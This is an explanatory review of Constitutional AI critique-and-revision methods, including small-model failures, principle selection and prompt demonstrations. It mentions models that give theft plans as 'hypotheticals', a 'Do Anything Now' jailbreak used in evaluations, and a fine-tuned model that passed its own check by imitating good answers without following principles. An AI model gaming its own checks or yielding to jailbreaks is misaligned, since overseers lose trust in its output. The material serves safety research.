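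This weakens the argument from transparency. If a model can ignore most of its critique and still produce a good revision, the critique only sometimes explains the change. Developers can measure how often it does. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a study of critique and revision on a writing benchmark, scores "critique adherence", or how well the revised text carries out the critique. A low score on harmlessness data would mean that the critiques are of little use to an auditor.

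A shorter critique might pass fewer of its mistakes on to the revision. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) reports that models revised translations differently when the same critique was compact or more detailed, even though the score and main recommendation stayed the same. One proposed explanation is that supporting detail gives the model several things to change. Nobody appears to have run this test on harmful answers, but the complaint about lower-income communities is the kind of secondary detail that a compact critique would omit.

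### Missing the harm and failing to remove it

In those examples, the model at least recognised that the original answer was harmful. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs* tested four open models that sometimes didn't, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and R1-Llama, a version of Llama trained to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers abliterated all four so that any improvement would come from critique and revision rather than earlier safety training. They ran one round of critique and revision on 90 HarmBench requests, 15 from each of six categories of harm.

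The critique request told the model to identify whether the answer was harmful, to recommend refusing "if necessary", and to describe the changes that would make a problematic answer harmless. The revision request told it to rewrite the answer using the critique and to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful.

Both Llama-based models improved substantially. R1-Llama did best and produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Its results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 31.6% against 49.0% for Llama-3.1. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved only a little. With 15 requests in a category, one answer changes the harm rate by almost 7 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one category.

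There were two kinds of failure. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 failed mostly because they didn't recognise harmful answers as harmful. Some of their critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful answer, which could have made the revision more dangerous than the draft. This is to be expected, because a model that misses the harm still has an instruction to analyse the answer and propose changes, so it suggests making the answer clearer or more complete.

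Llama-3.1 failed mostly at rewriting. It often identified the problem correctly, but then added warnings to the answer and left the harmful content in place. R1-Llama's remaining failures were a mixture of failing to identify the problem and failing to rewrite the answer.

The two failures need different remedies. A more accurate critique would help Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 but would do little for Llama-3.1, whose critiques were often right. The revision request already told Llama-3.1 explicitly to refuse harmful questions, so a clearer instruction may not be enough, and its finished revisions need checking.

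The researchers' benchmark tests suggest that the weaker models retained knowledge of what is harmful. After abliteration, Qwen-2.5 scored 53.7% on a test of whether everyday actions are morally acceptable, down from 73.7% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. It answered "no" to almost every question about whether something was wrong. Yet it could still pick out harmful situations in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. The researchers infer that the format of the question matters, and that better prompts could recover some of the lost ability to detect harm. A critique request could, for example, have the model choose from a list of harms before it writes anything.

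They also suggest that abliteration damaged the link between moral knowledge and its use in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 but spared the Llama models. The scores fit this poorly in one respect. After abliteration, Gemma-2 scored 71.8% on the moral test and R1-Llama 56.2%, but R1-Llama was far better at cleaning up its own answers. R1-Llama's reasoning training is a plausible explanation, but its developers started from the pre-trained Llama model, not the instruction-tuned version in the study, so other differences in training could also be responsible.

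The study doesn't include direct revision. Its revision request was enough on its own to tell the model to refuse, so a favourable critique may have led Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 not to, and they may have done better without one. Alternatively, abliteration may have left them unable to follow the instruction. Running the same 90 requests without the critique would settle this with little extra work. Other results that seem to support critiques have the same gap. For instance, the fall of at least 42 points in *Statutory AI* is measured from the original answers, so it includes whatever the revision request would have achieved alone.

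### Critique guided by a constitution

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It focuses on having several models debate a red-team prompt, but it also tests two ways for a model to correct itself. In self-revision, the model reviewed and revised its own answer with no guidance about what to look for. In self-critique, it followed the Constitutional AI method and revised its answer using human-written rules. Both methods ran for three rounds, and the LlamaGuard model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

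The researchers used two groups of three models. The first contained Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second contained Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and the R1-Llama model from the small-model study, this time with its refusals intact. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Unlike HarmBench, CoSafe hides the harmful request in an ordinary-looking dialogue.

| Test | Models | Single answer | Self-revision, no guidance | Self-critique with constitution | Debate with a questioner |
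|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | First group | 38.7 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| | Second group | 44.4 | 37.0 | 8.3 | 28.9 |
| CoSafe | First group | 7.4 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| | Second group | 8.1 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 5.8 |

On HarmBench, self-critique with a constitution was far better than unguided self-revision, and it improved all six models. But the self-critique models had both a critique step and a set of written rules, while the self-revision models had neither. The rules alone might account for most of the gain, and a direct revision prompt for harmlessness rewriting also names the harms to remove.

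In the debate results, too, explicit guidance about harm seems to matter a great deal on these requests, whoever supplies the criticism. In the best debate format, a separate model questioned the debaters about their answers but gave them no rules, and this did worse than self-critique on HarmBench. Debate did better only when the models had a memory of written safety lessons from their earlier mistakes. Even then, one of the four kinds of memory, used with the second group, did worse than self-critique (12.6% against 8.3%).

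The 8.3% error rate for self-critique also needs some caution. Asad and colleagues define the error rate over the answers from every round. If a third of those were unguided first answers, and 44.4% of the first answers were unsafe, the overall rate could hardly be below 14.8%. So either the 8.3% leaves out the first answers or the constitution already guided them, and in both cases the comparison with self-revision is too favorable to self-critique.

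On CoSafe, self-critique made things worse for both groups. Unsafe answers became more common in four of the six models, and Llama-3.2's rate rose from 6.8% to 12.8%. The researchers don't explain this. Fewer than one answer in ten was unsafe to begin with, so in most cases there was no harm to correct, and each extra round gave the model another chance to say something unsafe.

If critiques help mainly when the answer is bad, one option is to ask for them only then. In *Reflect*, the model first rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and it writes a critique and revision only if a rating falls below 3. Bell and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and 12 deliberately unusual principles. The first answers broke a principle 7.7% of the time and used 742 tokens on average. Reflect cut the violation rate to 3.5% and used 3,717 tokens. One cycle of Self-Refine, an earlier critique-and-revision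 method adapted here to use principles, reached 1.8% but used 7,277 tokens. Bell and colleagues call these two violation rates comparable, although Reflect's is nearly twice as high.

The model already followed a constitution of only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness well. With that constitution, Reflect's token use dropped to 591, while Self-Refine still used 4,502 tokens. The violation rate fell from 0.27% to 0.20% with Reflect and rose to 0.60% with Self-Refine. If the researchers used 500 prompts, as they did elsewhere, those rates correspond to 4, 3 and 9 violations in 1,500 ratings. That is too few to conclude that the extra critiques did harm, but the difference in token use is much clearer.

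### Who should write the critique

Rating an answer before deciding whether to critique it saves money only if the ratings are right, and a model that didn't see the harm while writing may not see it while rating. Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at recognising a violation than at avoiding one, and in their results models improved a lot when they checked their own work. Claude 3.5 Haiku's violation rate on the unusual principles, for example, fell from 47% to 13%. But some of those principles are easy to check, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. Noticing that a parallel is missing takes less judgement than noticing that a helpful answer would enable a crime.

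Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on its own revised answers and ran Reflect with the tuned model. The final answers could be worse than those from the untuned model. They suggest that the tuned model had learned to imitate how good answers look, even mentioning principles by name, and so passed its own check without following them. For harmlessness rewriting, this is a reason to keep the original helpful-only model as the critic instead of replacing it with the model it helped train.

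An alternative is to use a stronger critic. Zhang found that Llama 3-8B's revisions were often too poor to train on, and recommends, without having tested it, that a more advanced model oversee the small model's critiques and revisions and clean up the results before fine-tuning. Bell, Zhang and colleagues, the researchers behind Reflect, have since built something similar in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026). The model in training writes only the first answer. GPT-4.1 then identifies which principles the answer could follow better, chooses "KEEP" or "REVISE", and writes the critique and revision if needed. The smaller model learns from these examples to do the whole process itself.

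After a further stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those from prompted critique and revision in 67% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model. These results reflect the entire training method, so they don't isolate the effect of using GPT-4.1 as the critic. But they show that small models can learn to critique better than they do with prompting alone.

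A stronger critic's feedback also has to be usable by a weaker reviser. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* tested this on writing tasks, first replacing a small critic with a larger one while keeping the same reviser, then giving the same critique to a larger reviser. It concluded that a critique's usefulness depends on the model revising from it. In safety rewriting, Llama-3.1 had accurate critiques but couldn't carry them out. When a small model does the rewriting, a stronger critic should probably state the needed change explicitly. *CriticGen* (2026) offers modest support. Its 4-billion-parameter model was less successful at refining answers when its training left out either the written reason for a score or the suggested edit, and the two omissions hurt by similar amounts. That study measured general answer quality, not harmlessness.

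The third possibility is a separate judge that never writes for the model, or does so only after deciding that something is unsafe. Asad and colleagues keep their evaluator apart from the debating models because models that share a mistaken belief may be unable to correct one another. The critic needn't be much stronger to be useful. Their debates still became safer when a weaker open model replaced GPT-4o-mini as the questioner, and Reflect-Reasoning still worked when the judge during training was the original version of the model being trained. A critic that always objects is a worse idea. One debate format paired a "devil" model that rejected every answer with an "angel" that supported every answer, and it turned more safe answers into unsafe ones than any other format.

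A judge is especially useful for training data because a developer doesn't need a usable revision for every prompt. The judge can compare each revision with its draft, and the developer can discard pairs where the revision is still harmful or no better. This catches the kinds of failure seen in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, because the judgment depends on the finished text and not on how persuasive the critique was. It also works with direct revision, so a developer could use the tokens saved by skipping critiques to judge the results.

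## Choosing the principle for each round

Each round of rewriting needs a principle, with or without a critique, so a developer whose constitution has 16 principles must decide which one to use. There are four main options. The simplest is to use one fixed principle, with the same wording, in every round for every prompt. The second, used in *Constitutional AI*, is to draw a principle at random from the full list each round, regardless of the prompt, the answer and earlier draws. The third, contextual selection, is to choose a principle based on what is wrong with the answer. The last is to put the whole list in the prompt and let the model work out which principles matter.

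A fixed principle misses any problem its wording doesn't cover, and a randomly drawn one is often irrelevant. Contextual selection and giving the model the whole list avoid both problems if the model can tell what is wrong with its own answer. Small models sometimes can't, as the results above show.

### What extra principles add

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the constitution and found that this made no significant difference to how their harmlessness preference model scored the revised answers. One likely reason is that the principles overlap. The researchers describe many of their 16 principles as quite similar and concerned with harm in general, so a handful may already cover most of what the preference model penalises.

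Bai and colleagues argue for a longer list on other grounds. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a model improves by trying different answers and having them scored, so training it first on varied revisions should give it more to explore. It is less clear whether more principles produce more varied revisions. Bai and colleagues write in the caption to their graph that they found this, but in the main text they say they expect it and did not study it quantitatively. The expectation is reasonable, since a request to sound like a caring friend and a request to remove illegal content should lead to different answers. But sampling at temperature 1 already produces variety, and without a measurement nobody can tell how much the extra principles add.

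Kyrychenko and colleagues later found that a short list of principles could work as well as a long one, again for choosing between answers. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama-3-8B model on 11,230 conversations. For one copy, a model judged each pair of answers by a principle drawn at random from 58 written by Anthropic. For the other, it drew from a subset of 15. To choose the subset, the researchers had the model apply all 58 principles to 300 other conversations and grouped principles that tended to favour the same answers. They dropped near-duplicates and kept principles that consistently fell into the same group.

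The model trained with 15 principles resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better, scoring 0.679 against 0.580. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models scored nearly the same on direct requests for misuse (0.688 against 0.700) and were about equal on general knowledge and mathematics. The study didn't train a third model on 15 principles picked at random, so the results may show only that 58 were unnecessary, and not that the selection method picked better principles than chance would.

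When principles are drawn at random, near-duplicates also make their shared theme come up more often. A developer who adds three principles about children to a list that has one quadruples the number of entries on that subject, perhaps without meaning to give it more weight. Writing a constitution for random draws therefore involves deciding how often each theme should come up, as well as how to word each principle.

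### What random draws leave out

The published list of 16 makes those weights easy to work out. If $k$ of the 16 principles share some property, the chance that none of them comes up in $n$ independent draws is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{16}\right)^n.$$

Six principles (1, 2, 7, 10, 15 and 16) mention illegality or crime. Five (5, 8, 11, 13 and 14) deal with insensitivity, suitability for children, controversy, empathy and gender bias, without mentioning crime or harm in general. Only principle 8 is about children.

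| Result of the draws | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle that names illegality or crime | 62.5% | 39.1% | 24.4% | 15.3% |
| Only principles that name neither general harm nor crime | 31.3% | 9.8% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| The principle about children at least once | 6.3% | 12.1% | 17.6% | 22.8% |

Of the 182,831 red-team prompts in the original data, about 27,900 would have gone through all four rounds without a principle that mentions crime. For about 41,600 prompts, the model would have revised its answer at least once to make it more suitable for children, regardless of who asked.

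These figures are based on the wording of the principles, but a model can also object to faults that its principle doesn't name. A critique request about harm in general will often lead it to object to advice on theft, and principle 11, on commonsense ethical standards, might do the same. Almost a third of first rounds used a principle that named neither harm nor crime, yet the first revision removed most of the harm more reliably than it would have if the model had dealt only with the faults named. The table therefore overstates how often a harmful answer survives.

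Drawing a principle at random for each round makes it harder to tell why extra rounds help. Suppose that an answer about crime improves only under a principle that names crime. The chance of fixing it would rise from 37.5% after one round to 84.7% after four, even if revising again under the same principle achieved nothing. Some of the benefit of extra rounds may therefore come from covering more principles. The flat scores for constitutions of different sizes suggest that this effect is small on average, but an average over all red-team prompts could hide a sizeable effect on the few that depend on a particular principle. Comparing four rounds under one broad principle with four random draws, on crime prompts alone, would separate the effect of repeated revision from that of covering more principles.

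A developer can reduce the gaps without adding rounds. Independent draws repeat at least one principle within four rounds 33% of the time. Drawing without replacement prevents this and lowers the chance of missing all six crime principles from 15.3% to 11.5%. Reserving the first round for one of those six eliminates that chance and applies the broadest wording when the draft is most likely to be harmful.

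Bai and colleagues also drew principles at random when a model compared pairs of answers for the reinforcement-learning stage. They found that this made the resulting preference model notably more robust than using the same principle for every comparison. Random selection may not work as well for rewriting. When a principle is irrelevant to both answers in a comparison, the model's choice should be close to even. Because the researchers trained on the probabilities, such a comparison adds little information and does little damage. In rewriting, an irrelevant principle can leave a harmful answer in the training set, where the next model learns to imitate it.

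### Matching the principle to the answer

One experimenter tried to fix this problem in a course project. The example that prompted the project was a request for a way to steal a phone from a shop. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, condemned theft and then supplied a plan as a "hypothetical". The experimenter had it critique that answer under principle 14, which calls for the strongest argument that something in the answer is misogynistic. The model replied that it saw no direct evidence of bias, constructed an argument from one innocent word in the plan, and called its own argument far-fetched. It followed both the critique request and the revision request, but the revision only removed the supposed bias and left the advice on stealing in place.

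For contextual selection, the experimenter first reduced the 16 principles to 13 attributes, such as "harmful", "illegal", "sexist" and "age-inappropriate", and noted which attributes each principle covers. The model then labelled each of its answers with up to three attributes, or "none". For the theft answer it chose "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal". Each principle $p$ received odds according to

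$$\text{odds}(p) = |C_p| \cdot \log\frac{13}{|M_p|} \cdot \max_{a \in C_p} \log\frac{16}{N_a}.$$

Here $M_p$ is the set of attributes that the principle covers, $C_p$ is the set of those that also appear among the answer's labels, and $N_a$ is the number of principles that cover attribute $a$. The first factor raises the odds of principles that closely match the answer. The second keeps principles with long lists of harms from being chosen every time. The third favours rare attributes, so that an answer unsuitable for children has a fair chance of being paired with the one principle on that subject. A program converts the odds to probabilities and draws a principle.

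Principle 3 covers "harmful", "unethical" and "socially-biased", so it matches two of the three labels on the theft answer. Eight principles cover "harmful" and five cover "unethical", so Principle 3's odds are $2 \cdot \log(13/3) \cdot \log(16/5)$, or about 3.4. The gender-bias principle matches none of the labels, so its odds are zero.

The formula fixes the original example, but it doesn't strongly favour the most relevant principle. Principle 15 targets help with crime. If its attributes are "illegal" and "dangerous", as its wording suggests, it matches only one label and gets odds of about 1.8, roughly half those of principle 3, which never mentions crime. By the same calculation, the six crime principles have a combined chance of about 60% on this answer, compared with 37.5% under an even draw. A simple rule that any answer labelled "illegal" must get one of those six would do better.

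The experimenter then trained three versions of the model. The random version followed the original method. The contextual version used the formula and discarded every prompt-answer pair labelled "none", about 60% of all pairs. The mixed version chose a principle uniformly at random for pairs labelled "none" and used the formula for the rest. Each version started from 3,000 red-team prompts and 800 helpfulness examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the same numbers for a second stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model to favour the revised answer over the original.

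GPT-4o scored the models' helpfulness on MT-Bench. The experimenter first tried using language models to judge harmlessness too, but they misclassified answers that gave harmful information after a warning. The experimenter instead read each model's answers to ten prompts that Hugging Face had used for the same purpose. Each prompt appeared in four forms: alone, after an instruction to be safe, after a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without restrictions, and after both. The table shows how many of the ten prompts each model answered without harmful content.

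| Model | MT-Bench | Prompt alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.62 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Random, fine-tuned | 5.58 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contextual, fine-tuned | 5.35 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Mixed, fine-tuned | 5.74 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Random, with DPO | 6.01 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contextual, with DPO | 5.81 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Mixed, with DPO | 6.15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

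Contextual selection scored lowest of the three on helpfulness and was much worse at resisting the jailbreak. The experimenter attributes this to discarding 60% of the answers, which left about 1,200 red-team examples, compared with 3,000 for the other versions. With a much larger set of prompts, the better match between principle and answer might outweigh the lost data.

That explanation fits the jailbreak results better than the helpfulness scores. The contextual mixture had fewer red-team examples, so the 800 helpfulness examples made up 40% of it, compared with 21% of the others. One might therefore have expected the contextual model to stay more helpful.

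The kind of examples the filter removed may matter as much as the number. Mistral-7B-Instruct was not a true helpful-only model and already declined some red-team prompts, so many of the answers labelled "none" were probably sound refusals, and the contextual model would have trained on few of these. Other "none" labels were probably mistakes, so the filter probably dropped some harmful answers too. The mixed version gave those answers another chance to be revised, under a random principle.

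Ten prompts are too few to support most of this. A model that gave harmful answers to a quarter of such requests would still score ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so the perfect scores don't show that random and mixed selection are equally safe. The experimenter regards the difference between nine and ten as meaningless, because both nines on the fine-tuned rows came from the same borderline question about wifi hacking. The jailbreak gap is stronger evidence, because two equally safe models would split ten to four only about 1% of the time. But each version was trained only once, and the person who labelled the answers had designed the method. The helpfulness gaps between the three versions are small, at most 0.4 points.

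The most obvious way to treat an answer with no faults is to keep it in the training set unrevised, but none of the three versions tested this. Doing so would preserve sound refusals instead of editing them under an irrelevant principle. As with an escape clause, though, the labels would need a separate check.

### Confirming a violation first

In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*, Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) chose the principle before the harmful answer existed. An open model played both sides of a conversation, following a plan to break one or two principles sampled from a list of 127. A second model then checked whether the last message had broken them, and a rewrite followed only if it confirmed a violation.

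The researchers stress that the checking prompt should ask whether a violation occurred, not just how, so that the step works as a filter. Their prompt limits the check to "clear, direct, and extreme violations" and excludes minor ones. The model must quote the offending words, list the numbers of the principles broken, or write "NONE". The revision prompt includes those principles and the critique, so the rewrite targets a fault the checker has already located. It also includes an instruction to preserve the intent of the original message, which Bai and colleagues' requests lack.

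Only 25% to 35% of the dialogues passed the check by breaking a principle, even though the plan told the model to break one. DBRX, one of the open models, produced 107,683 dialogues, of which 37,952 ended up as revisions. Checking for relevance therefore discards most of the dialogues, although red-team prompts written by people might have a better yield. A developer who filters for severe violations also loses examples of the subtle harms that critiques are supposed to help with.

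Filtering also changes which principles appear in the data. If all 127 had appeared equally often, each would have accounted for 0.8% of the violations. For DBRX, a principle against carelessly encouraging illegal or unethical activity accounted for 2.0%, and one against threatening humanity for 0.2%. Lambert and colleagues advise developers to adjust how often they sample each principle based on earlier results. In a pipeline that starts from real harmful answers, the same adjustment would mean collecting more red-team prompts on the underrepresented subjects.

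The quality of the check depends on the model that does it. The open models couldn't produce stable critiques of their own conversations, so the researchers used GPT-4 for that step and the open models for the revisions. They suggested that newer open models might make GPT-4 unnecessary. They did not fine-tune a model on the data, so their report shows how to obtain relevant critiques but not whether relevance improves the trained model.

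### One general principle

A fixed principle avoids the relevance problem if it is broad enough to apply to any answer. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how broad a principle can be. Its evidence comes from preference labels, where a model picks the better of two answers, not from critiques or revisions. To make the comparison cleaner, the researchers skipped the SL-CAI stage and started reinforcement learning from a partly trained helpful model.

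"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compares two constitutions. The specific one addressed five traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to seek risk, with four principles for each. The general one told the model, in nine different phrasings, to prefer whatever is best for humanity. For every comparison, the researchers drew one principle at random from the relevant set, so the "single written principle" in the abstract is one idea in nine wordings. They then trained preference models of several sizes on the two sets of labels.

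At 175 billion parameters, the general constitution was nearly as good as the specific one at penalising statements of most of these traits. It did poorly on claims to a personal identity, favouring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, possibly because that trait is only weakly linked to the good of humanity. It seemed to work on the trait tests only at the largest model size.

The general constitution did better than expected on ordinary harm. In a test of 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed, the largest general model was more accurate than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. Smaller general models also did fairly well. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with the general constitution and human helpfulness data to be nearly as harmless as one trained with Bai and colleagues' 16 comparison principles. An assistant trained without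 the helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 steps.

Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle can replace much of a long list of specific ones, but that specific principles give finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of these methods, argues that a model fills in a phrase such as "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to detect before release. A general principle covers more cases, but the developer can no longer predict how the model will apply it.

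Revising an answer probably requires a more specifically worded principle than choosing between two answers does. A vague standard may be enough to separate two answers that are already written, but a model revising an answer has to decide what to remove and what to put in its place, and "do what is best for humanity" gives it little help with either. The result on ordinary harm is still encouraging for a fixed principle such as principle 1, which names seven broad kinds of fault, from racism to illegality, and falls between the two constitutions in generality.

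### The whole list at once

Giving the model every principle in one prompt avoids leaving the choice to chance. Covering all 16 in separate rounds would mean generating 33 texts per prompt, compared with nine in the original four-round recipe. Kundu and colleagues considered the equivalent for preference labels, averaging the model's choice over all the principles, but left it for later because of the computation required.

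In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues put the whole constitution in the prompt for deciding whether to keep or revise an answer. The model first reasons about which principles the answer breaks, which it upholds weakly and which are irrelevant. The model is instructed to keep an answer whose remaining problems are not "material enough to justify revision", and to judge the reply rather than whether the user's topic is harmful. The second instruction matters for red-team data, where the topic is nearly always harmful and a good refusal could otherwise look like a failure.

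The list of principles has to be present at every step. When Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine for the Reflect experiments, they had to rewrite its prompts to refer to the constitution wherever it applied. With the original prompts, the model judged its answers by the general values it had probably learned in training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and did worse on the researchers' own principles. A developer using ordinary harmlessness principles might never notice that the list was missing, because the values the model already had would mostly match it.

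Comparing the full list of principles with a random draw on the same red-team prompts would be more useful than either result alone. A model given all 16 principles at once may pay less attention to each and apply only the most obvious one. Repeated single draws would still be useful if a narrow principle, such as one about gender bias, could catch something the model overlooks when given the full list.

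*Beyond Preferences* compromises by putting a single principle in the critique prompt and a short instruction to refuse unsafe requests in every revision prompt. With that instruction, the revision of the theft plan might have been a refusal even though the critique was about gender bias. But the revision prompt also tells the model to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique", which conflicts with the refusal instruction when the critique has missed the real harm. A developer who borrows this template should probably delete the word "ONLY".

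## Demonstrations in the prompt and cleaning the output

A well-chosen principle doesn't help if the model responds with the wrong kind of text. Bai and colleagues attribute their model's mix-ups between critiques and revisions to confusion about its point of view.

They don't explain the confusion, but the format of a round makes it understandable. Anthropic had trained the helpful-only model on conversations in which it only wrote the assistant's next reply. In a round of rewriting, the model has to comment on the assistant's answer from outside and then write as the assistant again, all in one continuous text. The revision comes right after a discussion of what the answer got wrong, so the model can easily continue that discussion instead of writing the revision.

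A misplaced critique can get into the training data, just as "No revisions needed" can. The next model then learns to respond to questions by criticizing an answer the user never saw.

Bai and colleagues fixed the problem with few-shot prompting, which means placing worked example dialogues, or demonstrations, in the prompt before the real case. Every demonstration has the same labels in the same order, for the conversation, the critique request, the critique, the revision request and the revision. Language models tend to continue patterns, so five examples of what follows each label make it much clearer what to write next. The researchers don't report how often the confusion occurred, with or without the demonstrations. They describe the demonstrations and the principles as the only human supervision in the method, so the demonstrations deserve as close a reading as the principles.

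### The five published demonstrations

| Subject | Original answer | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning down a house for the insurance | Lists ways to start the fire, then warns that arson is a crime | Condemns the methods and the late warning | Apologises for agreeing to help and keeps only the warning |
| Whether to ask for sexual consent every time | Suggests that asking isn't strictly necessary | Objects to that suggestion and adds a point about children | Replaces the opening with a firm statement and keeps the rest |
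| Setting fire to a former boss's car | Advises against it and suggests a lawyer or a new job | Approves | Unchanged |
| Whether poor people on welfare are "self-entitled" | Rejects the stereotype and defends welfare | Approves | Unchanged |
| The precession (slow rotation) of Mercury's orbit | Explains it with several errors | Sorts the claims by how likely they are to be true | Softens or drops the doubtful claims |

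The arson and consent examples show a large revision and a small one. The arson answer is mostly instructions, so the revision keeps little of it. The consent answer has one bad claim at the start, and the revision keeps the last two sentences almost word for word. Both revisions leave out something from the critique. One criticism of the arson answer is that it omits physical danger, but the revision omits it too. The consent critique mentions children, whom the user hadn't asked about, and the revision doesn't. These examples may have encouraged the model to take the main point of a critique and ignore the rest, which would help explain why its revisions were usually better than its critiques.

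The most important demonstrations are the two in which the answer stays the same. Their critique request is one of those that assume a fault, but in both cases the critique simply approves of the answer. The revision then repeats the answer letter for letter, including the misspelling "Otheriwse" in the advice about the boss. These examples show the model that it can leave a good answer unchanged, even though the request includes no such option.

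The model didn't always apply this lesson, as the needless rewording in the second round of the grocery-theft conversation shows.

Bai and colleagues added the Mercury example for diversity, since the others are about harm. Its critique request is about whether the answer was truthful and suitably confident. The draft hedges a correct statement about Newtonian physics with "If I remember correctly" but cites an irrelevant theorem without hedging. The revision states the correct part plainly and drops the theorem, so the example shows that a revision can make an answer more confident as well as less.

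Of the five revision requests, only the one for Mercury explicitly allows the model to make no changes, yet the Mercury answer changes a good deal. The two answers that stay unchanged follow requests that don't give this permission. Intentionally or not, this means the model can't decide whether to edit from the wording of the request alone and has to look at the answer.

### What the model might copy by mistake

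A model can copy any feature of a demonstration, including ones that nobody meant to teach. All four harmlessness examples use the same critique request, which is principle 4, including its misspelling "precedings". The researchers draw the principle for the real case that follows at random. In every round, then, the model has just read four examples in which the request also asks for a check of the user's messages for harm. It could carry that habit into rounds where the principle doesn't mention the user, and lecture someone who asked an innocent question.

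In the later stage, where a model compares pairs of answers, the researchers drew a separate principle for each demonstration. That is harder to do with critiques because each one responds to a particular request. Writing the four harmlessness examples under four different principles would take an afternoon and probably remove most of the risk.

The arson critique also has "should be condoned" where the writer obviously meant "should not be condoned". The rest of the critique condemns arson at length, so the model is unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion.

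A less obvious risk is that the model copies the apology in the arson revision, which opens with "I'm sorry, I shouldn't have agreed to help." The apology makes sense there because the assistant agreed to help in an earlier turn, which stays in the conversation. But many red-team prompts are a single message, so the only agreement is in the harmful draft, which the researchers delete before training. A copied apology would then produce a training example in which the assistant apologises for an agreement that isn't in the conversation.

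The welfare answer begins by telling the user that their view is "inherently biased and harmful", and the critique describes the answer as thoughtful. Bai and colleagues don't link this demonstration to the harshness of their models in the reinforcement-learning stage, which probably came mainly from the long training. Still, an example that presents a rebuke as needing no improvement encourages a harsh tone.

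The Mercury revision introduces a small error by following its critique, which calls for a mention of Newtonian causes. The revised answer attributes part of the precession to these causes. This is true of Mercury's total precession, but the user asked about the *anomalous* precession, which is by definition the part that Newtonian physics can't explain.

Editing a demonstration can also break it. LangChain includes modified copies of the arson, consent and Mercury examples. It corrected the slip and removed the apology, but the new arson revision suggests a mental health professional to someone who wanted insurance money. In the Mercury example, LangChain deleted the hedge "If I remember correctly" from the draft but left the critique's remark that the statement should have been more confident, which no longer applies. Anyone who edits one part of a demonstration needs to reread the other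 parts.

LangChain handles roles better than the original. Its critique prompt leaves the revision requests out of the examples and ends with the label "Critique:", so the model sees only critiques before it writes one.

### Leftover opening phrases

Hugging Face had earlier encountered the same kind of announcements that Bevan found in his revised data. When it used Mistral 7B Instruct to rewrite answers, the revisions sometimes began with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response" or "based on the messages above". These phrases reply to the revision request, so they make no sense to a user who asked only the original question. A model trained on them would announce revisions of answers it had never given.

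The cause was probably the chat format. Hugging Face sent each critique and revision request as a message from the user, and developers train chat models to acknowledge such messages. Anthropic's prompts put the requests under their own labels.

Hugging Face added demonstrations to suppress these phrases. It generated new ones instead of reusing Anthropic's because the underlying models were quite different. In the example it published in full, a user wants ideas for pranking a boss, and the draft gives ten. The critique lists five harms in the answer and five more in the question. The revision explains why pranks can cause harm and, as Hugging Face wanted, starts with "I understand that you are looking for ideas" and doesn't mention being a revision.

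The example is less convincing as a lesson in rewriting. Most of the ten ideas involve impersonating the boss, and some could do serious damage, but putting a harmless joke in one's own email signature is fine. The revision drops that idea along with the rest and suggests nothing to replace it. The critique is also repetitive, since two of its five objections are about sending fake emails or documents. A model that copies this example would learn to leave out the polite opening, but also to reject a whole request because parts of the answer were bad. The consent example in Anthropic's set instead keeps whatever was sound.

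The data made with these prompts worked reasonably well for training. Hugging Face fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on a general set of helpful conversations, with and without the revised answers. Adding the revised answers raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, perhaps because the model that wrote them was already strong. After further preference training, the model avoided harmful content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline trained without the revised answers. With a jailbreak added, the model avoided harmful content on five prompts and the baseline on one. But Hugging Face didn't train a model on revisions made without demonstrations or count the leftover phrases before and after adding demonstrations, so its report that they were needed rests on what the team saw while building the dataset.

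Developers can also keep this text out by using a search pattern to extract the answer from the model's raw output, as NVIDIA does in a tutorial on running the whole method with Mistral-7B. The tutorial also recommends taking the draft answers in the demonstrations from the helpful model. This agrees with Hugging Face's decision to write new examples, and it makes sense because the demonstration drafts will then match the real drafts in length and layout.

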